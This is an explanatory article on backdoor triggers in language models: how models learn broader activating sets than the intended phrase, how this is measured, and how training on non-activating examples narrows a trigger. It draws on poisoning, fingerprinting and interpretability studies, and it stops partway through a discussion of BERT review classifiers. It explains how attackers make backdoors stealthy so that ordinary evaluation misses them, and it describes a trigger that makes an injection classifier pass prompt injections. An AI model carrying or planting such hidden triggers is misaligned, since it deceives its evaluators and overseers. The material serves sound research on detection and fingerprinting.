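# Narrowing a Learned Backdoor Trigger in Language Models Through Training

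## What a trigger is and what it means to narrow it

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model show a particular behaviour when a trigger is present and act normally otherwise. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a date or a whole situation. Security researchers study backdoors mainly as an attack, where someone slips doctored examples into the training data and later uses a secret phrase to change the model's behaviour. Model owners also plant backdoors to mark a model as theirs, and safety researchers plant them to test detection tools on a known fault.

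*EverTracer* (2025), a paper on tracing stolen models, writes the backdoor rule as a function that returns a fixed output if the input comes from the trigger distribution and a normal response otherwise. Trained models follow that function only roughly. A model that has learned to react to a phrase may also react to part of it, to the same words in another order, and sometimes to messages that look nothing like it. Narrowing a trigger means training the model so that fewer of these other inputs activate the behaviour, while the trigger still does.

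As a harmless example, suppose a developer trains a model to answer in French whenever a message contains the words "quiet copper harbour", and in English otherwise. Answering in French is the conditional behaviour, and the three words are the intended trigger, the input the developer chose to switch that behaviour on.

Several research models work in nearly this way. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, taught models to continue an English text in French after the words "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used three Latin words to trigger a switch to German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) analyzes Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a Latin phrase of nine tokens (words or pieces of words) that switches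 English to French. Souly and colleagues explain that a change of language is useful to study because it is objective and easy to measure, and because a more capable model does not score higher merely for being more capable.

### The activating set and the two errors

The phrase is what the developer had in mind. What the model has learned is its activating set, all inputs x for which

P(behaviour | x) > τ

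Here P(behaviour | x) is the probability that the model shows the behaviour when it receives x. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same message and counting the French ones. The tester chooses the threshold τ.

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a French-answering model tested on 100 messages of each kind after a first, careless round of training.

| The message contains | Example | Answers in French |
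|---|---|---|
| the exact phrase | quiet copper harbour | 96% |
| two of the three words | copper harbour | 64% |
| a synonym for one word | silent copper harbour | 38% |
| the words in another order | harbour copper quiet | 72% |
| nothing related | What time does the library open? | 2% |

If each row counts as a single kind of input, a threshold of 50% puts the exact phrase, the fragment and the shuffled version in the activating set. A threshold of 10% adds the synonym, and 1% adds everything else. A claim that a trigger is specific therefore means little without its threshold. Each row is also an average, so 38% could mean that every message with the synonym gets a French answer about four times in ten, or that 38% of those messages always get one and the rest never do. Only sampling repeatedly from the same message can distinguish these cases.

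The table shows two kinds of error: false activations, where the model answers in French to a message without the exact phrase, and missed activations, where it answers in English to a message that has it. Neither is informative alone, since a model that never answers in French has no false activations and one that always does has no missed ones. *CTCC* (2025), which describes a method for marking ownership of a model, therefore requires the probability of the planted response to be at least 1 − ε₁ on triggers and at most ε₂ on everything else, where ε₁ and ε₂ are small tolerances.

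Inputs without the exact phrase also come in two sorts. A clean input contains neither the trigger nor anything resembling it, like the question about the library. A near-trigger input contains something close to the trigger, like the three middle rows. Synonyms count as near-triggers because *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that English synonyms of a specially trained token often still switch the behaviour on, though how strongly varies a good deal between training runs. The usual measures give the following results for the table.

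| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered rate | French answers to the exact phrase | 96% |
| Missed activations | 100 − 96 | 4% |
| False-activation rate, clean inputs | French answers to unrelated messages | 2% |
| False-activation rate, near-trigger inputs | mean of 64, 38 and 72 | 58% |
| Near-trigger accuracy | 100 − 58 | 42% |
| Narrowness | 96 − mean of 64, 38, 72 and 2 | 52 points |

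Security papers call the triggered rate the attack success rate, fingerprinting papers call it the fingerprint success rate, and some papers call the false-activation rate the false triggered rate. One of the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned had a triggered rate of 96%, no false activations on clean inputs, and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%.

*CTCC* instead pools clean and near-trigger inputs into one false-activation rate, which can mislead. If the French model were tested on 900 clean messages and 100 near-trigger ones, the pooled rate would be 7.6%, which sounds tolerable even though the model gets most near-trigger messages wrong. With 100 clean messages and 900 near-trigger ones, the same model's rate would be 52.4%.

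Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) define narrowness in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* as the rate of the behaviour in the training context minus its average rate in other contexts, in percentage points. They exclude contexts that openly ask for the behaviour, because a message that says "please answer in French" should not count against the French model. In one experiment, they trained the small model Qwen3-4B to mention goblins. It did so in 56.0% of answers in the training context and 39.4% elsewhere, a narrowness of 16.6 points.

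The measure has two weaknesses. First, it depends on which other contexts are averaged. If the average included only unrelated messages, the French model would score 94 points instead of 52. Second, a low value is ambiguous. A model scores zero both if it never learned the behaviour and if it shows it everywhere, so narrowness should be reported with the triggered rate.

### How a trigger gets into a model

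Supervised fine-tuning is a common way to teach such a rule. The trainer starts from an existing model and a set of examples, each of them a prompt with the response the trainer wants. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the wanted responses become more probable. Zhao and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

L(θ) = −E[log f_θ(y | s, x)]

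where θ stands for the weights, x for the user's message, y for the wanted response, s for the fixed text in front of every message, and E for the average over the examples. For the French model, an activating example pairs a message containing "quiet copper harbour" with a French answer. A non-activating example pairs a message without the exact phrase with an English one. The average runs over the examples in the set and nothing else. If the set has no message with only two of the three words, the formula puts no direct constraint on how the model answers one.

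A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message, usually the same in every conversation. A common one is "You are a helpful assistant." Developers use it to give a model a role, a tone or a set of rules, and they often keep it fixed in fine-tuning data too. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, every example included the same instruction to answer questions briefly. Text that appears in every training example can become a trigger, whether or not anyone intended it to. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues treat the system prompt as the training context, and they count having no system prompt as a separate context.

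A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the corrected matrix is W + A·Bᵀ, where A and B are tall, thin matrices with only r columns each, and r is called the rank. With a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 32, the correction has about 262,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the original. Zhao and colleagues use rank 32 in their experiments, and *CTCC* also trains its fingerprints through LoRA. The correction's small size does not determine how narrow the learned rule will be. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines whether an adapter's backdoor responds only to its literal trigger or also to related inputs.

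### Who needs a narrow trigger

Makers of research models need to know which inputs produce the planted behaviour, because they use these models to test whether detection methods can find it. If the behaviour also appears on inputs they have labelled clean, they will mark a detector wrong for correctly flagging those inputs.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studies models that are triggered by situations and whose training data include near misses to sharpen the trigger condition. One of these models reacts to users who are obsessive about Harry Potter. Ordinary talk of Harry Potter still raised the paper's detection score about six standard deviations above its level on harmless text, and obsession with another franchise raised it by five. The score measures the model's internal activity, not its answers, so it does not show that the behaviour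 itself occurred on these inputs. It does suggest that a trigger's boundary stays imprecise even after training to sharpen it.

To help prove that a model is theirs, owners can plant a fingerprint, which is a secret query with a fixed reply, and later send the query to a suspected copy. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes this as using the backdoor mechanism for copyright protection instead of malicious purposes. If the reply also appears in ordinary conversations, it annoys users and is weaker evidence of ownership. Password locks use the same mechanism to restrict an ability, which the model should show only when the prompt contains the password. A lock fails if it gives the ability to someone without the password or withholds it from the rightful user.

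Most developers who fine-tune under a system prompt are not thinking about triggers, but the behavior they train can also appear without that prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with goblins and other creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. It applied those rewards only under the Nerdy system prompt, yet mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it.

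In actual use, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The other 97.5% of responses still contained a third of the mentions, though some of these were presumably in answers that were actually about goblins. When nearly all traffic lies outside the trigger, even a low false-activation rate can produce many false activations.

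Attackers want narrow triggers so that the backdoor goes unnoticed. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who needs a high success rate when the trigger is present and unchanged behaviour when it is absent, since ordinary evaluation can then miss the backdoor. Defenders would prefer a wide activating set, which gives them more chances to find the behaviour by accident.

### What narrowing is not

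Narrowing is easy to confuse with removal because both train the model on normal continuations. To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues inserted the exact trigger into ordinary texts and kept the original continuations, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. To narrow a trigger, a trainer instead pairs normal continuations with inputs that lack the exact phrase. In the invented table, removal would leave every row at about 2%, whereas narrowing should lower the middle rows and keep the top row at 96%. Removing one trigger can also suppress another. In Llama-3.1-8B, training against the German trigger suppressed the French one, although the removal data did not contain it.

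Filtering inputs at run time does not change the model's weights. Souly and colleagues describe defences that look for improbable words in a message, and others that alter the message so that the trigger no longer works. A filter in front of the French model might stop "harbour copper quiet" from reaching it, but the model's activating set would stay the same, and every input in that set would still trigger a copy run without the filter.

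Fingerprint designers often pick rare tokens, or under-trained ones that seldom appeared in the model's training data. Choosing a rare phrase before training makes users unlikely to type the trigger by accident, but it does not determine how the model responds to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each under the system prompt "The session number is 849172," which hardly anyone would write by chance. On general questions outside finance, the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time with that prompt and 48.8% of the time with other system prompts.

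## Why a model learns a broader trigger than the one it was taught

### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose the training set for the French-answering model has 500 messages with "quiet copper harbour", all answered in French, and 5,000 messages with none of the three words, all answered in English. Ignoring word order, a message can contain eight combinations of these words. The training set covers only two of them, so a rule can assign either language to each of the other six and still fit the data. That gives 2⁶ = 64 possible rules, including both "answer in French if all three words are present" and "answer in French if the message contains 'copper'".

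In real data, some ordinary messages will mention a harbour or a quiet room, and their English answers rule out some of the 64 rules. Copper comes up less often in conversation, and if no clean message contains the word, no example contradicts the rule that relies on "copper" alone.

A small calculation shows how a rule can be nearly perfect on the training examples and still be too broad. Suppose the model computes a score z that starts at −4 and rises by a fixed weight for each of the three words present. It then answers in French with probability 1/(1 + e^−z). The table compares two invented sets of weights.

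| Words in the message | Each word has weight 3 | "copper" has weight 7, the others 1 |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 99% | 99% |
| copper, harbour | 88% | 98% |
| quiet, harbour | 88% | 12% |
| copper | 27% | 95% |
| none | 2% | 2% |

Both versions have identical training loss because the training set contains only the top and bottom rows, but the sets of inputs that activate them are very different.

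A language model can also learn rules that no such sum expresses, including one that requires all three words, but the loss does little to favour that rule. When the correct answer has probability p, the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to the score has size 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once "copper" alone gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, further training on the same examples changes the weights very little. The remaining change does not favour the full phrase over the single word, because the two always occur together in these examples.

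### One distinctive token can be enough

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B to label user prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are text that tries to override a model's instructions. The intended trigger was the prefix "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". RFCs (Requests for Comments) are numbered documents that describe internet standards. Lelle made each activating example by adding this prefix to an injection prompt and changing the label to benign.

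The training set still included the original prompts with their correct labels, so each activating example had a counterpart that was identical except for the missing prefix. Only the prefix could explain the changed label. But every activating example contained the whole prefix, so the model could not learn from these examples which part of it mattered.

Lelle then tested 42 prefixes in 10 categories by placing each in front of injection prompts that the model had not seen in training. The table gives the share of these prompts that the model labelled benign. It also includes Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from another family, which Lelle trained with the same trigger. The Llama column shows the most reliable of three training runs.

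| Prefix | Qwen, 25 activating examples | Qwen, 50 activating examples | Llama, 25 activating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact trigger | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| trigger with changed capitals or spacing | 98% | 100% | 74% |
| other RFC citation with a section number | 92% | 96% | 26% |
| RFC citation without a section | 81% | 90% | 27% |
| section number only | 3% | 5% | 27% |
| other technical standard with a section | 20% | 17% | 48% |
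| other technical standard without a section | 16% | 18% | 59% |
| legal or regulatory citation | 3% | 5% | 48% |
| random rare words | 3% | 3% | 22% |
| claim of authority | 1% | 1% | 8% |

Qwen learned something close to "RFC followed by a number", which resembles the right-hand column of the invented weights. With 50 activating examples, other RFC citations activated the behaviour 96% of the time, while citations of standards such as ISO 27001, with the same kind of section number, did so 17% of the time. Removing the section number from an RFC citation made little difference, and the section number alone had almost no effect. Lelle had expected Qwen to learn a structural pattern instead, such as "any technical authority followed by a section number", because a small LoRA correction might encode that more compactly than an exact phrase.

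Lelle calls this token-level generalization. Testing only ISO citations would have made the trigger look fairly specific, but trying other RFC numbers would have shown that the number hardly mattered.

### The same phrase in another model, and a different phrase in the same model

The Llama column shows that the distinctive token can differ from the one a person would pick. Other RFC citations were weaker triggers for Llama than citations of ISO standards. To find out why, Lelle sorted the test prefixes by their first letters. In the two runs that had learned the trigger reliably, prefixes beginning with the lowercase word "per" activated the behaviour 96% and 89% of the time, compared with 10% and 6% for other prefixes.

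In these two runs, the model's boundary followed its tokens. The phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", meant as a negative control, activated the behaviour 90% and 85% of the time, though it has nothing to do with standards or sections. Llama's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, splits "perfunctory" so that its first piece is the same "per" token that opens the trigger. The trigger in capital letters starts with a different token and activated the behaviour only 8% and 5% of the time, even though a human reader would see it as far closer to the original.

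Lelle also gave Qwen a different trigger, a seven-word claim of administrator permission that ended in the code "A7X". With 25 activating examples, the triggered rate for this phrase averaged 79% over three runs, and no other category of prefix exceeded 3%. Slightly altered versions of the phrase also worked. In a run where the exact phrase worked 82% of the time, changing the code to "A7Z" or replacing "authorized" with "approved" lowered the rate only to 78%, while writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%.

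Lelle infers that Qwen had learned a feature made of several tokens, perhaps because the phrase contains no single rare word like "RFC". This is plausible, but the test included only three altered versions of the phrase and no fragments of it, so it does not show which words were necessary. The new trigger also differed from the old one in length, rarity of words and meaning, any of which could explain the different result. Lelle also cannot explain why Qwen relied on "RFC" and Llama on "per", but suggests that the two models may differ in how they divide text into tokens, how often they saw each token during pre-training, or how much weight they give to the start of a prompt.

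### How the boundary changes with more examples and a larger adapter

The Qwen model's triggered rate rose sharply between 10 and 25 activating examples, rather than in proportion to their number. With 10 examples the rate was 2%. Averaged over three runs, it was 31% with 15 examples, 56% with 19 and 92% with 23, and it reached 100% with 25. With 18 to 22 examples, results often differed between runs, partly because different random draws of prompts produced backdoors of different strength. Qwen 2.5 7B needed fewer examples. Its rate averaged 26% with five examples and 96% with 15, though individual runs with five ranged from 3% to 58%.

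Other RFC citations began to set off the backdoor over the same range of activating examples, but they lagged behind the exact trigger. With 20 activating examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations 26%. With 25, the figures were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the model first memorises the exact phrase and later reorganises around the more compact RFC feature.

A simpler explanation fits equally well. The classifier outputs the more probable label, so a prefix changes the answer only if it pushes the score past a threshold. If another RFC citation has, say, 80% of the exact trigger's effect, it will often fall short when the trigger is barely strong enough. As the trigger grew stronger, both would pass the threshold, so the boundary would widen without any reorganisation. These comparisons use only one adapter for each number of examples, which is not enough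 to decide between the two explanations. The ratio between the two rates also did not rise steadily. It was 64% with 15 examples, 49% with 20 and 92% with 25.

Under either explanation, training until the exact trigger works every time can also make similar triggers work reliably. A model with a triggered rate of 53% may seem to have a narrower trigger than one at 100% only because it has learned everything less well.

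The LoRA rank had a similar effect on reliability. With 25 activating examples, adapters of rank 8 had a triggered rate of 53%, while those of rank 16 and rank 32 reached 100%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 95% and 97%. The smallest adapters therefore learned the backdoor less reliably from the same examples. These results don't show whether a low rank also gives a narrower trigger, because Lelle reports only how often the exact trigger worked for these adapters.

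These results come from a single-author preprint that used one dataset of 546 ordinary training examples and models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The Llama results come from three adapters trained with the trigger, one of which responded to it only 30% of the time. The difference between 96% and 17% is large enough to be convincing for the Qwen adapter that produced it. The exact thresholds, such as 23 examples for a reliable backdoor, are unlikely to hold for another task.

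### Fragments, synonyms and gaps

Earlier experiments had shown that models react to altered triggers, with results that vary by alteration. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, a model with only 80 million parameters, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They added a phrase to 5% of the positive reviews and left the labels unchanged, so the model learned to associate the phrase with a positive label. They then put the phrase at the end of negative reviews and counted how many the model classified as positive.

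In one experiment, the phrase was "Give your honest opinion." and the training data were long film reviews and restaurant reviews. The table gives the results for restaurant reviews and for a separate set of short film reviews.

| Text at the end of a negative review | Short film reviews called positive | Restaurant reviews called positive |
|---|---|---|
| Give your honest opinion | 100% | 100% |
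| Give your truthful opinion | 100% | 94% |
| Give your sincere opinion | 100% | 97% |
| Give your candid opinion | 96% | 67% |
| Give your honest | 91% | 50% |
| honest opinion | 88% | 38% |
| Give your opinion | 64% | 18% |

A model fine-tuned on the same reviews without the phrase made this mistake for 16% of the short reviews and 5% of the restaurant reviews, even when they ended with the full phrase. Every fragment in the table therefore kept some of the trigger's effect. The fragments worked better on short reviews, possibly because a short text has fewer words that point to a negative verdict.

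Changing "honest" to "truthful" lowered the rate on restaurant reviews by 6 points, while deleting "honest" lowered it by 82. The trigger evidently required a word in that place, but a word of similar meaning was enough. Raghuram and colleagues attribute this to the fact that synonyms have embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model, that are close together.

Similarity of meaning does not reliably predict which substitutes will activate the backdoor, however. For a model trained on the short film reviews with the trigger "tell me seriously", replacing "seriously" with "earnestly" kept the rate at 97% and "sincerely" kept it at 91%, but "solemnly" gave only 16%. The paper's text lists "solemnly" as a successful substitute, which its own figures contradict. The low rate for "solemnly" suggests that the model did not respond to just any adverb after "tell me".

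"Seriously" alone was also a weak trigger. It made the model call 21% of the short negative reviews positive, against 99% for the full phrase. Lelle's Qwen model, by contrast, responded to almost any RFC citation. The ordinary training data may partly explain the difference. Raghuram and colleagues counted 11 ordinary negative reviews containing "seriously", which served as accidental examples of the word not activating the backdoor. A prompt dataset is less likely to contain ordinary mentions of RFCs.

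A model could also learn the phrase's position as part of the trigger, but a fixed position in training did not always have this effect. A model trained with "tell me seriously" at the end of short reviews had a triggered rate of 99% when the phrase came at the end, 68% when it came first, and 35% when it was placed at random. A model trained with the phrase always after the tenth word responded to it in every position, at rates from 83% to 97%.

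Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, repeated this kind of test on larger models and added a condition with several triggers. They fine-tuned three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters on classification tasks, using the name "James Bond" as the trigger for a wrong label. They also taught some models other two-word names as triggers, choosing names whose embeddings were either very close to those of "James" and "Bond" or further away. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 3B gave the wrong label on tasks it had not trained on. It gave the wrong label about 20% of the time without any trigger.

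| Text in the input | Trained on "James Bond" only | Also trained on very similar names | Also trained on less similar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| James | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| Bond | 41% | 52% | 45% |
| one word between the two | 74% | 89% | 70% |
| three words between | 45% | 87% | 49% |
| twenty words between | 44% | 86% | 46% |

In the model trained on one name, "James Bond", each word alone roughly doubled the rate of wrong labels. If the two words acted independently, each changing its share of the answers that would otherwise have been right, the rate with both would be about 58%. It was 87% when the words were adjacent, so the model had also learned something about the pair. With three words between them, the rate fell to about what one word produced. Reversing the order to "Bond James" also lowered the rate considerably.

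Training on several similar names weakened these restrictions. "James" alone then worked 71% of the time, and twenty intervening words made almost no difference. Training on less similar names, which served as a control, also added triggers, but the results stayed close to those of the model with one trigger. The broadening therefore came from the similarity of the triggers and not merely from their number. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model forms a shared representation of the related names. For someone who wants a narrow trigger, this means that varied wording in the activating examples teaches the model to tolerate variation.

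### How the network recognises a trigger

These experiments examine only the model's inputs and outputs. The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B can also be studied inside the model. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the model's makers added 25,600 passages with the French trigger throughout its pre-training data. In the samples that *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reproduces, an ordinary English passage switches to French immediately after the trigger.

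Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, first tested which variations of a three-word Latin trigger would make the model switch languages. The words in their original order worked 98.9% of the time. Four of the other five orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. When the trigger's nine tokens were shuffled across word boundaries, the model favoured French for 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. The learned trigger therefore depended much more on the spelling of the words than on their order.

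This model passes text through 32 layers, each of which adds to a vector kept at each token position. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms what is already at a position and adds the result. The vector at the last position determines the next token.

Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching to find out which components matter. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with the trigger's embeddings replaced by noise, so that it continued in English. They then repeated the second run but copied in one component's activity from the first run. If D is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones, the effect of the copied component is

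Recovery = 100 × (D_patched − D_corrupt) / (D_trigger − D_corrupt)

For instance, if D is 5.5 with the trigger and −2.4 without it, a component that raises D to 1.55 recovers 50% of the effect.

The trigger's information reached the last position in layers 3 to 7. No single attention head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most important heads together accounted for only 20 to 25%. The authors think these heads first assemble each Latin word from its tokens, then add the three words together at the last position. Addition gives the same total in any order, which would explain why the model accepts most rearrangements as long as all three words are present. Addition does not explain why a complete reversal works less well, but the authors suspect that reversal moves the words away from the positions that later heads usually attend to.

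After layer 7, the signal stayed at the last position but was represented differently from ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to distinguish French from English text. In layers 17 to 26, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, although the model was about to continue in French. The MLP in the final layer converted the signal into higher scores for French words and accounted for about 62% of the effect.

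The paper describes the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's direction for natural French. This claim is less well supported than the probe result, because the paper also reports that the French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. The evidence supports the narrower claim that probes trained on ordinary text cannot detect the signal in those layers. The finding that damaging the last position at any layer stops the switch also needs some caution, because all the computation that selects the next token must pass through that position, and damaging it can make the output incoherent.

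Lelle used a related method on Qwen and found the important changes elsewhere. Lelle removed the triggered signal, rather than restoring it, by replacing parts of the backdoored adapter's activity with that of an adapter trained without the trigger. On a sample of 30 prompts, replacing the output stage of the MLPs in layers 18 to 21 lowered the triggered rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the values that attention passes between positions left the rate at 47% or higher, whichever layers Lelle chose.

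The two studies tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict about the middle of the network, where Kulumba and colleagues found no MLP that contributed positively. Lelle's comparison isolates what the backdoor training changed. It cannot show where recognition begins, because an adapter trained without the trigger also processes the letters "RFC" and carries that information forward. Lelle also patched only one part of attention and left out the queries and keys, which determine which tokens each head attends to, so the test is too narrow to support the conclusion that attention is not involved. Kulumba and colleagues' model learned its trigger from thousands of passages during pre-training, while Lelle's learned from 25 examples through a LoRA adapter. Lelle's result also comes from a single pair of adapters.

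A repair experiment by Sivapiromrat and colleagues adds some support for the role of MLPs. They reset parts of a backdoored Llama model to their original weights and retrained those parts on clean data. Repairing all the MLPs this way reduced the average triggered rate from 90% to 27%, close to the model's usual error rate, while repairing only the embeddings left it at 87%. Repairing only the MLPs in layers 0 to 20 gave 34%, compared with 49% for layers 7 to 27, so the first seven layers mattered more than the last seven.

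None of these studies identified a component that checks whether the whole phrase is correct. In Gaperon, at least, many small contributions add up to a signal, and a different input that produces a similar sum has a similar effect.

### Predicting the activating set of a new trigger

These studies give good reason to expect false activations on inputs similar to "quiet copper harbour", though they are a weak basis for predicting which ones. In all of them, some altered version of the trigger worked far more often than chance, usually one that shared tokens with the original or replaced one word with a close synonym. Phrases that shared only the trigger's structure were weaker, at least in Qwen. A tester should therefore try fragments, synonyms and rearrangements of the three words before other phrases about colours and ports.

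The model might rely on "copper" because it is distinctive, as Qwen relied on "RFC". It might rely on "quiet" because it comes first, and then any message that starts with that word could get a French answer. It might also need all three words but accept them in nearly any order, like Gaperon. These experiments are not enough to predict which will happen, and a result from one base model may not apply to another, since the same prefix had different effects in Qwen and Llama. In trigger reconstruction, the search for unknown inputs that produce a behaviour, the shortest phrase found may therefore be one that the developer never used.

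The percentages are even harder to transfer. Apart from Gaperon, these models are classifiers with only a few possible labels, so a slight change in score can change the answer, while a French reply requires a change that lasts for many tokens. Short phrases may also be a poor model for longer contexts, and trained behaviour probably leaks from one system prompt to another for additional reasons.

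The results also show what happens when trainers don't deliberately mark the trigger's boundary. The fine-tuning studies by Lelle, Raghuram and colleagues, and Sivapiromrat and colleagues did not add examples that pair part of the trigger with a normal answer. In the example at the start, the training set lacked six of the eight word combinations, which a developer can add.

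## Training on examples that must not activate the behaviour

The most direct way to rule out a wrong rule is to add training examples on which it fails. When the French-answering model was trained only on messages with all three trigger words and messages with none of them, 64 rules fitted the data. Suppose the developer adds 500 messages that mention a "copper harbour" without the word "quiet", all with English answers. Any rule that switches to French for those two words alone gets all 500 wrong, and training pushes the model away from it.

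### The combined objective

With these additions, the developer minimises two averages together:

L(θ) = E_A[−log f_θ(y | x)] + λ · E_N[−log f_θ(y | x)]

E_A is the average over activating examples, E_N is the average over non-activating examples, and λ sets how heavily the non-activating examples count. As before, θ is the weights, x is the message and y is the wanted response. Many trainers don't choose λ explicitly but pool all the examples and count each one equally, which makes λ the ratio of non-activating to activating examples.

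The value of λ matters most while the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of input. Suppose it answers in French with the same probability p whether a message contains "quiet copper harbour" or only "copper harbour". If the loss depends only on the choice of language, it is −log p − λ log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model answers both kinds of message in French half the time. With λ = 5, this falls to 17%, so the trigger mostly fails. With λ = 0.2, it rises to 83%, so the fragment mostly works. Once the model can distinguish the two inputs, it can make both terms of the loss small, so λ matters much less.

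E_N covers only the kinds of input that the developer included. Each kind contradicts a different wrong rule.

| Non-activating example | Message in the French case | Rule that it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| clean input | What time does the library open? | always answer in French |
| part of the trigger | We reached the copper harbour at noon. | one or two of the words are enough |
| wrong order or position | harbour copper quiet | all three words are enough, in any arrangement |
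| lookalike | silent copper harbour | anything similar is enough |

One kind of example that must not activate the backdoor cannot replace another. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle's examples without the prefix kept the model from learning to label all prompt injections as benign, but other RFC numbers could still activate the backdoor.

### What partial triggers do to the boundary

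Suppose a trigger consists of two words, and let x₁ and x₂ measure how strongly each word is present, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and activates the behaviour when the score is above zero.

Many linear classifiers can separate the same examples. The maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. Its weight vector w is the shortest for which every activating example scores at least 1 and every normal example scores at most −1. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example, called the margin, is 1/‖w‖. A linear classifier trained for long enough on separable examples with the loss above approaches the same boundary, so choosing the maximum-margin classifier is not arbitrary.

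Suppose first that the only normal example is (0,0), with neither word, and the only activating example is (1,1). The two words together must raise the score from −1 to 1. The smallest weight vector that does this has each word contribute half the increase, so w = (1,1) and b = −1. A message with only one of the words then scores 0, which is on the boundary, and the training data don't determine which side it should fall on.

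Once (1,0) and (0,1) are added as normal examples, a message with only one of the words must score at most −1 and a message with both must score at least 1. Adding either word to the other must therefore raise the score by at least 2. The smallest weights that satisfy this are w = (2,2), with b = −3.

| Input | Trained on (0,0) and (1,1) | Trained on single words as well |
|---|---|---|
| neither word (0,0) | −1 | −3 |
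| one word (1,0) or (0,1) | 0 | −1 |
| both words, weakened (0.7,0.7) | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| both words (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| margin | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The single words no longer activate the behaviour, but the boundary has moved towards the full trigger and the margin has halved. A weakened trigger of (0.7, 0.7) used to activate the behaviour and now does not. In a real model, a misspelling or a very long message might weaken a trigger this way.

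Longer triggers make both effects larger. If the trigger has n words and the only normal examples are clean inputs, each word has weight 2/n. Any two words of "quiet copper harbour" then score +0.33, which is enough to produce a French answer. If the developer also adds every message that lacks one trigger word as a normal example, each weight rises to 2 and the margin shrinks by a factor of n, from 0.87 to 0.29 for three words.

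A language model can do more than add up words. If it had an extra feature that equalled 1 only when both words were present, single-word examples would reduce the margin from 0.87 to 0.61 instead of halving it. The example therefore shows the direction of the trade-off, but the size of the trade-off depends on whether the network already has, or can learn, such a feature.

### Counting the partial triggers

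Each of n trigger words can be present or absent, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Excluding the full trigger and the clean input leaves 2ⁿ − 2 partial triggers. That is 2 for two words, 6 for three, 30 for five and 1,022 for ten, so a developer using a long trigger cannot easily write examples of them all.

Some partial triggers are more useful as training examples than others. In the French case, English examples of the three two-word combinations reduce the 64 possible rules to 8, which differ only in how they treat single words. Seven of the eight are odd. One, for instance, would answer "copper" in French, "copper harbour" in English and "quiet copper harbour" in French. A weighted sum of the three words cannot produce any of these seven rules. With the weights from the margin example, a message with all three words scores 1, and the score falls to −1, −3 and −5 as words are removed, so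 excluding the two-word fragments also excludes the single words.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, trained on only these largest fragments, the n combinations that each leave out one word of an n-word trigger. This takes 3 sets of examples instead of 6 for a three-word trigger, and 5 instead of 30 for a five-word trigger. They don't give an explicit reason, but the argument about weighted sums provides one, and their results are consistent with it.

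### Yang and colleagues' test on review classifiers

This work is now mainly of historical interest as a test of models, because it used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned as a classifier. The researchers first trained it to mislabel film reviews that contained the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend." The full sentence produced the wrong label 96% of the time, the fragment ending at "friends" 94%, and "I have watched this movie last weekend" 93%. A model without the backdoor made this error on 6 to 7% of the reviews. People often write such fragments in real reviews, so this backdoor would frequently activate by accident.

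Yang and colleagues then replaced the sentence with three of its words, "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". Their activating examples contained all three at random positions. For the non-activating examples, they inserted each pair of these words into other reviews and left the labels unchanged.

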